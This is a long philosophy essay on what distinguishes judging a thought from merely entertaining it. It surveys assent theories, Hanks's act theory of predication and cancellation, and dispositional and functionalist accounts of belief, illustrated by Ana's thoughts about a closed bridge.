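Writing Frege's judgement stroke in front of a sentence does not amount to judging the sentence true. A calligrapher who copied a page of Frege's proofs because she liked how they looked would copy the strokes too. The stroke can still be useful among logicians who agree to write it only in front of what they judge to be true. Similarly, assent cannot be an extra word in Ana's inner speech. Even if she always thought "Yes!" when she made up her mind, she could also imagine thinking "Yes!" while rehearsing a false excuse for missing dinner.

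### Price on preference and confidence

In *Lecture 9* of his Gifford Lectures, Price is still reconstructing the traditional theory of assent, which takes reasonable assent as the typical case. Such assent ends a period of wondering, in which a person has several alternatives in mind along with the evidence for each. Ana at her map may incline towards "closed" when she remembers that repairs were due this month, and towards "open" when she remembers that a neighbour drove across on Sunday, but she has not yet assented to either. This suspense may last only a moment, as when Price wonders whether his watch is slow and then looks at a clock in the corridor. It may also last a lifetime, as it does for some agnostics.

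Assent has two components, preference and confidence. Preference is settling on one alternative and rejecting the others. Price thinks this is why people describe assent as a choice. For example, after waiting an hour and a half for John, someone may "decide" that John has missed the train. Nobody can half-choose an alternative. Price compares the thinker to a motorist at a fork, who can stop as long as he likes but must take one road or the other if he goes on.

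Confidence comes in degrees, from suspecting that something is so, through having an opinion, to complete conviction. Price thinks the scale need not be continuous, and finds it more plausible that confidence rises and falls in small jerks. He also distinguishes the degree of confidence from its stability. Ana may be convinced today that the bridge is closed and waver tomorrow, even though she has learned nothing new.

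This analysis helps with a disagreement between John Locke and John Henry Newman. Locke thought that assent has degrees, which fits confidence, and Newman thought that people either assent or do not, which fits preference. The analysis also explains why Ana is uneasy about her locked front door, because she favours "locked" but is not completely confident. Unlike Kriegel's explanation, this one does not require her to think about her own judgements, so it can also apply to a small child.

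It is less clear what Price means by preferring an alternative. He must mean preferring it as the true one, which is hard to tell apart from judging it to be true. Other kinds of preference can occur without judgment. Ana would prefer the bridge to be open, but that is a wish. Choosing "closed" over "open" when she plans her route may be mere acceptance. If she hears only that one of the city's three river crossings is shut, she may think the bridge a likelier candidate than the tunnel or the ferry without thinking that it is the bridge. Price describes how assent is related to doubt and evidence, but he does not break it down into anything simpler.

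Price's description also fits Ana at her map better than Ana at the junction. He allows that people often accept things without question, with no alternatives in mind, and says that they then have neither preference nor confidence. If Ana accepts the road sign without question, she judges that the bridge is closed but does not assent to it in the full sense he describes.

### Whether anyone can judge at will

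Hume argued that people cannot believe whatever they like, although talk of choosing to assent suggests that assent is something a person does. Ana could not judge that the bridge is open with the detour sign in front of her, even for a prize of a thousand pounds.

In *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will*, Roeber reports that nearly all epistemologists agree that nobody can believe at will, and argues that they have no good reason for this view. He defines doing something at will as deciding to do it and then doing it, with the intention directly causing the act. Ana can raise her arm at will. She can also bring herself to believe that the kitchen light is on by walking over and switching it on, but this does not count, because she has changed her evidence. On the view Roeber opposes, people with normal human capacities could not believe anything at will, even in an imaginary situation,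 so a single possible case would refute it.

He looks for one where the evidence is good but not overwhelming. A family is walking across a meadow towards a brownish object in a distant tree. The daughter says it is a bird and the son says it is rubbish. At first they cannot tell, and they ought to suspend judgement. When they get close the object flies away, and they ought to believe that it was a bird. Since their evidence improves gradually, there may be a point at which it supports believing and suspending judgement equally well. The evidence at this point already favours the bird, because if it were evenly balanced, the family ought to suspend judgement.

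Roeber uses the term "equipollent case" for a situation in which a person thinks her evidence permits both believing a claim and suspending judgement about it. She doesn't feel compelled to do either, but is drawn more strongly to each than to disbelief. She can think the evidence permits both responses even if it never does.

Roeber's main example is a murder trial. Two friends have heard all the evidence against Jones. One thinks Jones is guilty and the other is unsure, and they agree that both responses are reasonable. The undecided friend feels no pressure either way. He would rather risk being wrong than miss the truth, so he decides to believe that Jones is guilty. He thinks to himself "Okay, Jones did it", to affirm the correct answer to the question. Roeber says the friend has judged at will that Jones is guilty, and argues that this judgement is itself a belief, so the friend has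 also believed at will.

The step from judgement to belief is controversial. Nishi Shah and David Velleman hold that a judgement is an act that may or may not produce a lasting belief, while Boyle holds that it expresses a belief. Roeber prefers to treat judgement and belief as the same thing, though he says he is not convinced that this is right. The important claim for the two-step picture, however, is that the friend can decide to judge. His choice is narrower than that of Price's motorist, because he can judge "guilty" or withhold judgement but cannot judge "not guilty".

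William Alston held that we automatically believe whichever alternative seems most likely at the time. Roeber replies that he finds one theory of knowledge more plausible than its rivals but suspends judgement about all of them. Perhaps he cannot help suspending judgement in that case. But the friend at the trial finds Jones's guilt considerably more plausible than her innocence, and feels free to go either way.

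Other critics say that nobody can judge something true for merely practical reasons, such as a cash prize. Roeber replies that the friend, who is trying to get the answer right, has no such reason. A person can likewise assert something at will because she thinks it is probably true. Still others say that people can control when they perform a voluntary act and how long it lasts. Roeber replies that people snap their fingers at will without controlling how long the snap lasts.

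These replies answer several general arguments against judging at will, but they do not establish that the friend has judged. Davidson's example of the actor shows that producing the right words is not enough, so Roeber relies on the friend's aim of affirming the correct answer. But a quiz contestant who picks a city at random also aims at the correct answer, and may have no opinion about what it is. Roeber notes that philosophers often call lucky guesses beliefs, and suggests that guessing at will might be a way of believing at will. But those philosophers are at least as likely to be using "belief" loosely.

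The friend might also only be accepting Jones's guilt as a premise. Roeber rules this out by specifying that the friend never treats her guilt as true while thinking she may be innocent. But that state of mind is hard to maintain for someone who also thinks he could reasonably have stayed undecided.

Roeber points out that "I can do it, so somebody can" is a valid argument, while "I can't do it, so nobody can" is a hasty generalisation. But the valid argument helps only if the person is right about what he did. Roeber also cites a study by John Turri, David Rose and Wesley Buckwalter, which found that ordinary people's intuitions conflict with the view that belief is never voluntary. Those intuitions may reflect how people use the word "believe" more than what they can do.

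If Roeber is right, assent is sometimes voluntary, but only when the evidence seems to leave room for it, and Ana still has no choice when she reads the sign. If he is wrong, assent might still be an act, since people draw conclusions without deciding to. Frege's talk of recognising a truth suggests something similar. Price describes a person who considers several answers until one "feels right". He says that "decide" is too active a word for this, and that the answer recommends itself to the person.

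But this makes assent harder to understand. The obvious models for it are saying yes to a proposal and choosing a road, and a person could refuse to do either. If Ana cannot refuse, her act of assent begins to look like the feeling of conviction it was meant to replace. Van der Schaar reports that Frege held that judging cannot be compared to anything else. If so, calling it assent names the difference between Ana's thought at the junction and her thought at the map but does not explain it. Some philosophers conclude that the mistake was to start with a neutral thought and look for something to add to it.

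## The view that thinking something of an object is already judging

The assent view starts with a complete thought, one that is true or false but that someone can have without accepting it as true. Some philosophers doubt that such a thought is possible. When Ana thinks that the bridge is closed, she has in mind the bridge and the property of being closed. She could have both in mind without thinking anything true or false, just as a list reading "the bridge, closed" is neither. Something has to join them, and the usual answer is predication, the act of attributing a property to an object. The American philosopher Peter Hanks adds that attributing a property to an object is already taking the object to have it. If he is right, Ana does not first think of the bridge as closed and then accept the thought. It is then puzzling how, at her map, she seems to think of the bridge as closed without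 taking it to be so.

### What joins the bridge to being closed

For Frege, contents are abstract objects that represent the world independently of people, and people represent the world by being related to them. Reiland (2019), in *Predication and Two Concepts of Judgment*, reports critics' complaints that Frege explains neither how people come to be related to such objects nor how an abstract object can be about something like a bridge. The critics hold instead that contents represent the world only because people do.

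Bertrand Russell took a step towards this view. He treated judging as a relation between a person and several separate things. When Ana judges that the bridge is closed, the relation holds between her, the bridge and being closed. Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that a judgement must contain something that can be true or false, and a collection of separate things does not. Hanks, Scott Soames and Indrek Reiland think Russell was nearly right. On their view, a person does relate the separate things to each other, but in doing so she performs a single act that has a content.

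Before Ana can predicate anything, she has to think of the bridge, but only in the way that someone who shouts a friend's name across the street thinks of the friend, without saying anything about him. She also has to bring the property of being closed to mind without yet attributing it to anything. This must be possible, because she needs "closed" to form the property of being not closed, and she can form that property without thinking that anything is closed. Then she predicates the property of being closed of the bridge. Reiland warns against treating these as three parts of a sequence, since we would have to ask what joins them together. He thinks the first two acts only make the predication possible, and that the predication itself has no parts.

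This avoids the regress, but if predication has no parts, we can say little about how it joins things, except that it does.

García-Carpintero, in *Pretense, Cancellation, and the Act Theory of Propositions*, doubts that contents need joining. He takes a content to be a property that the world has or lacks, such as being a world in which the bridge is closed. He thinks we have to explain how sentences, maps and states of mind represent anything, but not why properties apply to some things and not to others. Contents themselves represent only in an extended sense, as a statue of a lion is fierce.

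García-Carpintero still allows that contents depend on acts such as asserting, but he distinguishes specific from generic dependence and thinks contents depend on acts only generically. If a content depends on acts specifically, a particular kind of forceful act is part of what that content is. If it depends on them only generically, it could not exist unless there were some such acts. Forged banknotes depend generically on real ones, because nobody could forge money if there had never been any, but no forged note is real. Similarly, there might be no thoughts to entertain if nobody had ever judged anything, but Ana could still entertain one today without judging it.

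### Hanks and Soames on whether predicating is neutral

Soames accepts that predication connects the property of being closed to the bridge, but he thinks predication is neutral. Someone who predicates being closed of the bridge entertains the thought that it is closed, but must also endorse that thought to judge that it is closed. His view therefore keeps the two steps of the assent theory and adds an account of where the neutral thought comes from.

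Hanks thinks neutral predication is incoherent. If the bridge is open and Ana predicates being closed of it, she represents it falsely and so makes a mistake. But she could not be mistaken about whether the bridge is closed without taking a position on it, so predicating must involve taking one. He compares predicating to sorting marbles by colour, where putting a green marble on the red pile is an error only if it counts as classing the marble as red.

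The argument works well for Ana at the junction but badly for Ana at her map. If she supposes that the bridge is closed when it is open, her supposition is false, but she has made no mistake. Hanks can reply that supposing is a special case, in which something interferes with the predication. Soames will say that it is an ordinary case, and that a person can think something false without making a mistake whenever she has not endorsed it.

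Critics have found a similar difficulty in what Hanks says about questions. He treats asking whether the bridge is closed as a separate way of combining the bridge with being closed, rather than as predicating being closed of it and then asking whether the predication is true. But someone who asks the question does not commit herself to the bridge being closed, so on Hanks's own theory an act can combine an object with a property and remain neutral. Predication may still be committal, but it is hard to see why it must be.

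Hanks's treatment of questions is part of a broader attack on the distinction between force and content. According to a review of his book *Propositional Content*, he rejects two versions of the distinction. The first is that "The bridge is closed", "Is the bridge closed?" and "Close the bridge!" share a content. The second is that contents themselves are not assertive. In support, he points out that linguists assign different kinds of meaning to statements, questions and commands. García-Carpintero replies that the same linguists also recognise forceless meanings that all three share.

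Hanks also has a simpler argument. He imagines Barack Obama walking into a room, seeing Hillary Clinton in a chair and judging that she is sitting. Obama does not first contemplate the possibility that she is sitting and then decide that she is. This description also fits Ana reading the detour sign better than Price's picture of a thinker who settles on one of several alternatives. It doesn't refute Soames, because he could say that Ana predicates and endorses in the same instant. As García-Carpintero points out, the dispute is about whether the act explains the neutral content or the reverse, and timing does not settle that.

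### How cancellation works

Geach's inference about the bridge is an obvious problem for Hanks. Ana's brother can assert its first premise, "If the bridge is closed, Ana is late", while thinking that the bridge is open. But if he predicates being closed of the bridge when he says the "if" clause, and predicating is judging, then he judges that the bridge is closed.

This difficulty does not arise for Soames. On his view, the brother only entertains the thought that the bridge is closed. Someone who asserts the second premise, "The bridge is closed", performs the same neutral predication as the brother and also endorses it.

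In *On cancellation*, Hanks still treats predication as assertive but says that its context can deprive it of its usual effect. The brother does predicate being closed of the bridge, but the word "if" creates a context in which doing so does not amount to judging or asserting anything about it. The brother's attention then shifts from the bridge to the proposition that the bridge is closed, which Hanks identifies with the type of act anyone performs in predicating being closed of that bridge. The brother then predicates a relation between this proposition and the proposition that Ana is late, and only this last predication commits him to anything.

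Hanks has a notation for this, which borrows Frege's ⊢ but uses it for the act of predicating. A plain judgement about the bridge is

⊢ ⟨the bridge, CLOSED⟩

and the judgement that either the bridge is closed or the station is mistaken is

⊢↑ ⟨(~⊢ ⟨the bridge, CLOSED⟩, ~⊢ ⟨the station, MISTAKEN⟩), OR⟩

The "~" marks a cancelled predication, and the arrow marks the shift from the bridge and the station to the two propositions about them. The sign ⊢ appears inside the clauses as well as in front of the whole, so the clause and the plain judgement involve the same type of act. So Hanks can say that the second premise of Geach's inference repeats what is in the first, which is necessary for the conclusion to follow.

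Other contexts have the same effect. An actor who announces on stage that the bridge is closed predicates without asserting, and Ana presumably does too when she rehearses her excuse for missing dinner. In *Varieties of cancellation*, the Collège de France's abstract of his 2021 talk, Hanks argues that looking for one explanation of all these cases is a mistake. He thinks each case is easy to explain on its own, and that once we understand each one, there is nothing further to understand.

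Hanks also argues that even Frege needs cancellation, because if declarative sentences normally carry assertoric force, as Frege held, then "if" must cancel the force of the clause that follows it. Hanks admits that one could avoid this by denying that the declarative form has any conventional tie to assertion, as François Recanati has done. But Frege's need for cancellation is in any case less pressing than Hanks's. For Frege, the thought a sentence expresses remains even if a convention about the sentence lapses. Hanks has no thought that is independent of force, because he relies on force to hold the thought together.

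### Whether anything is left after cancellation

Reiland turned this into a dilemma. If the word "if" removes the force of the predication, nothing joins the bridge to being closed, and the clause becomes a list. If the word removes only the commitment, something neutral must still join the two, which means Soames was right.

Hanks replies that cancelling a predication adds to it without taking anything away. He draws on the British philosopher Michael Dummett's remark that an actor does more than assert, because he acts out the making of an assertion rather than merely expressing a thought. Hanks thinks that the brother similarly performs a complete, forceful predication in a context that changes its significance.

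This is believable for the actor, since everyone in the theatre can see what suspends his commitment. It is much less believable for denial. If the brother says "It is not the case that the bridge is closed", Hanks has to say that the brother predicates being closed of the bridge, with the predication's force intact, while denying that it is closed. The brother is speaking sincerely, with no stage to suspend his commitment. Hanks needs to explain how "not" keeps the inner predication from committing the brother to the bridge being closed, not just assert that it does.

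The Korean philosopher Jinho Kang argues that Hanks's argument against Soames also counts against Hanks himself. If nobody can represent the bridge as closed without taking a position, the brother cannot do so inside an "if" clause either. *Cancelled Predication and Target-Shifting*, a reply in Korean, concedes that this is a good criticism and that Hanks has not answered it well, but offers him a better answer. The brother's cancelled act may be neither true nor false, but it directs him to the type of act it belongs to. That type does have a truth value, which settles whether the whole sentence is true. This would preserve the logic of "if" and "or", but it requires the cancelled act to belong to the same type as an ordinary judgement. If every act of that type takes a position on whether the bridge is closed, the brother's act does not belong to it. If the type includes acts that take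 no position, it is hard to see why Hanks should call it assertive.

Recanati tries to escape the dilemma by treating unasserted clauses as a kind of simulation. His lectures, *Philosophie du langage et de l'esprit* (2025), revive the position that Geach associated with Spinoza, on which every thought has force unless something about its context inhibits it. A person's state of mind then results from the thought's force and whatever opposes it. The inhibition can be there from the start. Someone who opens a novel already knows that it is a novel, so she does not believe the first page even briefly. Ana's brother can similarly simulate judging that the bridge is closed and work out what would follow. The force joins the parts of the thought within the simulation, but he is not really committed to the bridge being closed, because he is not really judging that it is.

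García-Carpintero thinks Hanks and Recanati both rely on a mistaken conception of fiction and pretence. The appeal to simulated judgement may also be circular. If the brother has to represent the bridge as closed in order to simulate judging that it is, the simulation presupposes what it was supposed to explain.

Other philosophers accept that contents are forceful but do not appeal to cancellation. Several of them spoke at the same conference as Hanks, and their abstracts appear in the Collège de France's booklet *La distinction force/contenu* (2021). Silver Bronzo proposes that the clause after "if" is a simulation of a forceful proposition and has neither force nor a truth value. This avoids the dilemma, but Bronzo then has to explain Geach's observation that the truth of an "either ... or" sentence depends on the truth of its parts.

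Michael Schmitz thinks the force is still there. On his account, supposing is a "higher-level act" that operates on an assertion, and the brother presents a position he has not taken. Schmitz supports this by comparing "if it is raining" with "To make it rain, dump silver iodide into a cloud!" Neither speaker asserts that it is raining, but the first treats rain as a possible fact and the second treats it as a goal. Schmitz thinks the clauses could not differ in this way if they had no force at all. A defender of Frege might attribute the difference to "if" and "to make it", which are not part of the shared content.

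Reiland agrees with Hanks that predicating is judging, but denies that the brother predicates being closed of the bridge at all. Someone who can judge that the bridge is closed can also think about that judgement without making it, much as he can think about a promise without making one. Reiland calls this grasping. The brother grasps the judgement that the bridge is closed and says how it is connected with the judgement that Ana is late. In Geach's inference, the reasoner only mentions a judgement in the first premise, then makes it in the second.

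This works well for "if", "or" and "not", where a larger judgement operates on the smaller one. Ana at her map is a harder case, because she is thinking about the bridge, and it would be odd to say that she is thinking about a judgement. Ghalbi argues in *Grasping a Proposition and Cancellation* that people can represent things without committing themselves, and that Reiland therefore still needs a notion of cancellation.

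### Kimhi and Rödl on force and content

Hanks and Soames both build judgement out of simpler acts. Irad Kimhi and Sebastian Rödl think it is a mistake to do this at all, and that a judgement has no component that a person could hold neutrally or cancel.

In *Thinking and Being* (2018), Kimhi is troubled by a gap between logic and psychology. It is a law of logic that the bridge cannot be both closed and not closed. It also seems impossible for Ana to judge both that it is closed and that it is not, at least with the two thoughts clearly together in her mind. If contents are distinct from acts of judging, the first fact is about contents and the second is about people, and we must further explain why they match. Kimhi thinks there is only one fact here. Judging that the bridge is closed and judging that it is not are opposite exercises of a single capacity, and exercising it in one way excludes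 exercising it in the other.

Kimhi accepts Geach's observation that the same proposition can occur asserted or unasserted, but denies that force must come from outside the proposition. When the brother says "if the bridge is closed", he displays an assertion without making one, as a mime can display the act of opening a door without opening anything. We understand the mime's movements through the real act. They do not contain a neutral core of door-opening to which a person who really opens a door adds something. This is close to simulation, but Kimhi does not think that the "if" clause is a part from which one builds the whole judgement. His critics find this the hardest part of his view to accept, because logicians have had great success in treating clauses as such parts.

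Rödl, in *Self-Consciousness and Objectivity* (also 2018), starts from the idea that a person who judges is aware of judging. When Ana judges that the bridge is closed, she understands herself to be judging it, and to be judging as she should. Rödl holds that this understanding is the same act as her judgement about the bridge, not a second judgement about herself, so we cannot separate what she judges from her judging it. He can agree with Frege's followers that the words "I judge that" do not add the judging to a content, and say that nothing could add it because it is already internal to the content.

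A follower of Rödl can say that when the brother says "If the bridge is closed, Ana is late", he is aware of judging that her lateness would follow from the closure. This is true, but it doesn't explain how the "if" clause and the second premise can concern the same thing. Disagreement raises the same problem, since Frege's followers can say that Ana and her brother take opposite views of a single content, which includes neither of them. Rödl would answer that this explanation seems clear only because we are used to it. Both authors may be right that the distinction cannot be fundamental, but we would still need to describe the difference between Ana at the junction and Ana at her map.

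### Thin and rich judging

Part of the disagreement may come from the word "judge". Reiland uses "S-judging" (S for semantic) for the thin judging that comes with any predication, and "E-judging" (E for epistemic) for the rich judging that interests philosophers of knowledge, which consists of settling a question in light of one's evidence.

Reiland explains the first difference by comparison with speech. The British philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished saying something from what a person does in saying it. In Reiland's example, the sentence "Koristame ruumi(d/t)" means "Let's clean the rooms" in Estonian and "Let's decorate the corpses" in Finnish. A speaker who uses it with its Estonian meaning tells people to clean the rooms, and in doing so may be requesting, ordering or advising. Reiland thinks that thin judging is similarly part of every act with a content, including guessing and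 hypothesising, whereas rich judging is one such act among others.

Thin and rich judgements also have different standards. The only standard for a thin judgement is truth, whereas a person who makes a rich judgement without enough evidence is irrational even if she happens to be right.

Thin judging may also occur below the level of the person. Suppose Ana is driving on a hot day and the road ahead looks wet. She knows that it is a mirage and judges that the road is dry. On an account that Reiland finds plausible, some mechanism in her visual system has attributed wetness to the road, and she merely receives the result. There is then a judgement in her, in the thin sense, that the road is wet, although in the rich sense she judges that it is dry. Rich judging could not happen in this way, because the person does it and is responsible for it.

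This distinction makes Hanks's view easier to accept, because if predicating something of an object is judging only in the thin sense, it need not involve making up one's mind. But neither kind of judging quite explains the difference between Ana at the junction and Ana at her map. Reiland finds thin judging even in hypothesising, which is roughly what Ana is doing at the map. Rich judging requires a person to have considered the question first, and Ana may simply believe the sign at the junction without doing so. Reiland notes that Quassim Cassam thinks people form beliefs from perception and testimony without judging in this rich sense.

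Hanks would say that Ana predicates being closed of the bridge both at the map and at the junction, but that at the map the predication is cancelled. When her brother speaks aloud, the word "if" shows what cancels the predication, and when an actor speaks, the stage does. At the map, Ana has only the silent sentence "The bridge is closed", the same one that goes through her mind at the junction. Hanks could say that her wondering cancels the predication, but she counts as wondering partly because she has not judged, so the explanation would be circular.

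Recanati's discussion of fiction is more informative. He describes readers as storing what a novel tells them separately from the picture of the world that guides their behaviour. Derek Matravers objects that readers of a newspaper report also imagine a situation they are not facing themselves. On his view they imagine it first and then accept it or not, which is the two-step picture again. Recanati's description at least gives a way of telling Ana's two thoughts apart. At the junction, the thought that the bridge is closed makes her turn towards the tunnel, but when she has it while looking at the map, she stays in her chair. But then whether her predication is cancelled depends on the thought's later effects.

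## The view that judging is a matter of what the thought does afterwards

Perhaps those later effects are what make the thought a judgement. When Ana thinks at the junction that the bridge is closed, she turns towards the tunnel and works out that she will be late for dinner. She would be surprised to see a bus coming off the bridge. Unless something changes her mind, she will still believe it tomorrow. When she has the same thought over her map, none of this follows. On the simplest version of the view, the two thoughts differ only in their effects, just as two otherwise identical switches differ if only one is connected to a lamp.

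The view accounts well for the cinema tickets and front door examples, which are difficult for the theory that judging is a feeling. Whatever Ana feels, she pays fifty-six pounds in the first case and stays in bed in the second, so her conduct matches her judgement. The view also explains why her brother can often tell what she has concluded from what she does.

### From acting as if to a network of effects

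Gilbert Ryle gave an influential version of this view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In a passage that Schwitzgebel quotes, Ryle describes someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. This person readily tells himself and others that it is thin, objects when someone denies it, and draws conclusions from it. He also skates warily, shudders, dwells on possible disasters and warns other skaters. For Ryle, believing that the ice is thin consists in being prone to do all these things, not in doing any one of them.

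Price compares this approach with the theory of assent in the first of two Gifford Lectures called *The Dispositional Analysis*. On both views, entertaining a proposition is something that happens in the mind. On the dispositional analysis, nothing further has to happen there for the thinker to believe the proposition, but the thinker must also have a disposition, which is a tendency to do or feel certain things if the occasion arises.

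The simplest suggestion is that believing something is being disposed to act as if it were true. R. B. Braithwaite defended a version of this in the 1930s. Price finds it hard to say what "as if" means here. If acting as if toadstools were poisonous means acting like someone who believes they are, the definition is circular. If it means acting in a way that would make sense if they really were poisonous, a man who firmly believes they are can still fail the test by eating one he has mistaken for a mushroom. To excuse him, we have to say he did not believe the thing on his plate was a toadstool, which makes the definition circular again because it relies on the word "believe".

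Price avoids the circle with an idea from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. A person who comes to believe something adds it to her stock of premises and can then use it, usually together with other premises, to work out what to do. The man at breakfast had "toadstools are poisonous" in his stock but not "this is a toadstool".

Even with this repair, action is too narrow a test. Price believed that dry land once joined England to the Continent, but he had never had occasion to act on it. King Canute disbelieved his courtiers' claim that he ruled the sea, yet he acted on it by ordering the tide to go back, because he wanted to refute it. In *Another Version of the Dispositional Analysis*, Price therefore adds hope, fear and especially surprise to the test. If he believes a colleague has gone away for the weekend, he is a little surprised to see a light in the colleague's rooms on Saturday evening.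 Price thinks surprise is about the strongest evidence we can have that someone believed something, and that its degree indicates how confident they were.

In the second lecture called *The Dispositional Analysis*, Price adds that belief in a proposition tends to spread to its consequences. If someone says that a college quadrangle is square, and two minutes later is not at all surprised to find one side three yards longer than the next, we doubt that he believed what he said, or suspect that he is half asleep. Belief weakens when it spreads to consequences that are only probable. Ana may be sure that the bridge is closed but only fairly confident that there will be a queue at the tunnel.

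Functionalism, the causal approach that Kriegel criticises, generalises this by including a state's typical causes as well as its effects. As Schwitzgebel summarises it, to believe that the bridge is closed is to be in a state that tends to result from seeing, hearing or inferring that it is closed. That state tends to make a person say so, and do whatever would get her what she wants if it were closed. It also combines with other beliefs, so someone who also thinks that Ana is late if the bridge is closed will conclude that Ana is late. Surprise seems to presuppose belief, since people feel it when a belief turns out to be false, but functionalists can avoid a vicious circle by defining the whole network of states together.

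These are all accounts of believing, a lasting state, whereas Ana's judgement at the junction is an event. Price connects the two by retaining assent, which he says either starts a belief or shows one the person already has. When Ana reasons from the closure to her lateness, her assent to the premise shows an existing belief and her assent to the conclusion starts a new one. A philosopher who wanted to do without assent might say that judging is simply having a thought that starts or shows the corresponding belief.

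Walker (2015), in *Enquiry and the Value of Knowledge*, argues that this definition leaves something out. People can show a belief without realising it. In an example from Christopher Peacocke, someone sincerely affirms that foreign degrees are as good as degrees from her own country, but her hiring decisions show that she does not believe it. If judging differed from supposing only because it starts or shows a belief, people could make the same sort of mistake about their own reasoning, and think they were supposing something for the sake of argument when they were judging it. Walker finds it hard to make sense of that.

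A further difficulty is that Ana may only be recalling the radio line even though she already believes that the bridge is closed. Her dispositions do not make the recalled line a judgement just because she has them while recalling it, so the effects have to come from the thought itself.

### Carruthers on sentences that are thoughts

Suppose that the sentence "The bridge is closed" goes through Ana's mind at the junction, and that she would not have turned without it. According to Carruthers, in *Conscious thinking*, it doesn't follow that the sentence was her thought. The sentence may only have made her aware of a wordless thought, which then made her turn. After all, the detour sign also made Ana turn, but only by making her think that the bridge was closed, and nobody would call the sign her thought.

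Carruthers therefore holds that an inner sentence is itself a thought if it has the causes and effects distinctive of that thought, and if it does not produce those effects through another event with the same, or nearly the same, content. In his example, the sentence "The world is getting warmer" leads someone to walk to work. The sentence is the thought if it combines with the person's other beliefs and desires to directly produce the intention to walk. It is not the thought if the mind must first translate it into something wordless with the same meaning. Carruthers needs this condition for an argument about how people know their own thoughts, but it is also a useful test of when inner sentences are themselves thoughts. He describes three ways in which a sentence might pass it.

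On one model, unconscious thinking takes place in Mentalese, a supposed language of the mind distinct from any spoken language. This thinking produces inner sentences, which a further system for monitoring and directing thought then processes. If that system works directly on Ana's English sentence "The bridge is closed", the sentence counts as a thought in its own right, in addition to her Mentalese thought that the bridge is closed. Following Daniel Dennett, Carruthers suggests that people may be able to learn some inferences only when the premises are in words. He cites experiments by Berry and Broadbent as evidence that people can solve some problems only while putting them into words. This evidence supports his view less than it seems to, because he has already conceded that a sentence could be indispensable to reasoning without being the thought.

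On another model, unconscious thought also uses natural language, but without the sound. Linguists use the term "Logical Form" for a level of grammar that removes certain ambiguities. For example, "Every driver avoided a bridge" has one Logical Form when it means that they all avoided the same bridge, and another when it means that each avoided some bridge or other. On this model, Ana's unconscious thoughts consist of such structures, and her conscious thoughts consist of sentences that she hears or speaks in her head.

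The remaining model comes from Keith Frankish, who developed an idea of Dennett's. In this model Ana makes a decision, whereas in the models just described, mechanisms in her mind process the sentence without her deciding anything. "The bridge is closed" comes to mind, and she adopts a policy of using it as a premise from then on, both in working out what is true and in deciding what to do. Carruthers says such a policy can have many of the same effects as a belief, and so amounts to a kind of "virtual belief".

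He offers these models only to show that a sentence could be a thought. They do less to show what makes the thought a judgement, since the person in his example already has the sentence in mind "in judgmental mode". When Ana looks at her map and wonders about the bridge, her silent sentence might also have its effects directly, but they would be effects of wondering, such as looking up the radio station's number. The functionalist still has to say which effects distinguish judging. Frankish's model does give an answer, which is that the person decides to use the sentence as a premise, but people also do this with sentences they do not believe.

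### Reasoning from what one does not believe

A defence lawyer may think that her client probably robbed a warehouse, but still prepare the case on the premise that he is innocent. She infers that somebody else had a key, sends an investigator to find out who, and turns down a deal with the prosecution. For months the premise guides much of what she thinks and does. Because his innocence is in her stock of premises, Price's repaired version of the acting-as-if theory seems to imply that she believes he is innocent, but she doesn't.

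In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance*, L. Jonathan Cohen treats belief as passive and a matter of degree, and acceptance as an active, all-or-nothing policy. He would say that a lawyer can accept her client's innocence without believing it. He also asks whether a jury's verdict should declare what the jurors involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept.

Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept something in one context and not in another. Walker quotes Bratman's example of a man planning a building project. Each contractor can give him only a range of costs. To avoid starting something he can't afford, he takes it for granted that every bill will come in at the top of its range, and decides on that basis whether to do the whole job at once. If someone offered him a bet on the actual total,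 he would reason differently.

One could insist that the man does believe the bills will be that high. Walker replies that the man may also think they will probably fall in the middle of the range. If he believed both, his beliefs would conflict, and we could criticise him for it. But he may be perfectly reasonable, because he is only guarding against an expensive mistake.

He is not merely supposing that the bills will be high, either, because he actually splits the job in two. Someone who supposes something for the sake of argument can reach only conditional decisions, such as "If the bills are that high, I will split the job in two." Similarly, the lawyer sends the investigator, so her premise has more of the effects of a belief than a supposition would.

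A functionalist can still distinguish her from someone who believes the client is innocent by looking at a wider range of effects. She would not be surprised to learn that a camera had recorded him in the warehouse, though she might be dismayed. She would not bet her savings on his innocence or lend him the keys to her house. She will stop using the premise when the trial ends, even though she has learned nothing new about the robbery. Ana, by contrast, would rely on the closure in any plan to which it was relevant, and would stop only if she forgot it or came to doubt it.

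These differences are matters of degree. People often fail to carry a belief from one part of their lives to another, and a lawyer might spend so long on a case that she never has occasion to drop the premise. Walker looks for a sharper distinction in Matthew Soteriou's work on how a thinker treats a premise while she is using it. Someone who supposes that the bridge is closed treats this as a rule she has imposed on her own reasoning, and expects to reach a conclusion that begins "if the bridge is closed". Someone who assumes it for practical purposes also treats the rule as self-imposed, and recognises that she adopted it partly for practical reasons. Someone who judges that the bridge is closed does not regard the rule as self-imposed. This would also explain why people don't mistake judging for supposing, since which one a person is doing depends partly on which she takes herself to be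 doing.

The distinction fits the lawyer and the builder well, but a functionalist may not be able to use it. Soteriou says that a person who judges takes her reasoning to be constrained by a fact she acknowledges. Acknowledging that the bridge is closed is very close to judging that it is. To avoid explaining judging in terms of itself, the functionalist would have to describe this acknowledgement by its further effects, and would then be relying on surprise, betting and lending keys again.

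### Effects that come late or never

Suppose Ana reads the detour sign, thinks the bridge is closed, and a second later a lorry hits her car. She is knocked unconscious before she can turn the wheel, and when she wakes up she has no memory of the drive. She never used the thought as a premise and never had the chance to be surprised. She still seems to have judged that the bridge was closed. If judging consisted in the thought's later effects, whether she had judged would depend on whether the lorry hit her.

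The natural reply is that dispositions exist even when nothing triggers them. Price's example is sealing wax, which is sticky while it is in the candle flame and for perhaps ten seconds afterwards, whether or not anyone seals a letter with it. Similarly, Ana's thought disposed her to turn towards the tunnel, and she would have done so if the lorry had not hit her. The disposition also need not last. A motorist may believe for a second or two that there is a pool of water on the road ahead, and then realise that it is a mirage. The view should therefore concern what a thought is apt to do at the time, without requiring that it persist as a belief, although judgements usually do.

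Dispositions can also be present but blocked. Price imagines a man who believes that a mixture of coal gas and air is explosive, smells gas in his cellar, and strikes a match. Price argues that this doesn't prove the man lacked the belief, because he may have panicked. He adds that the phrase "losing one's head" describes people whose emotions stop them from acting on what they believe.

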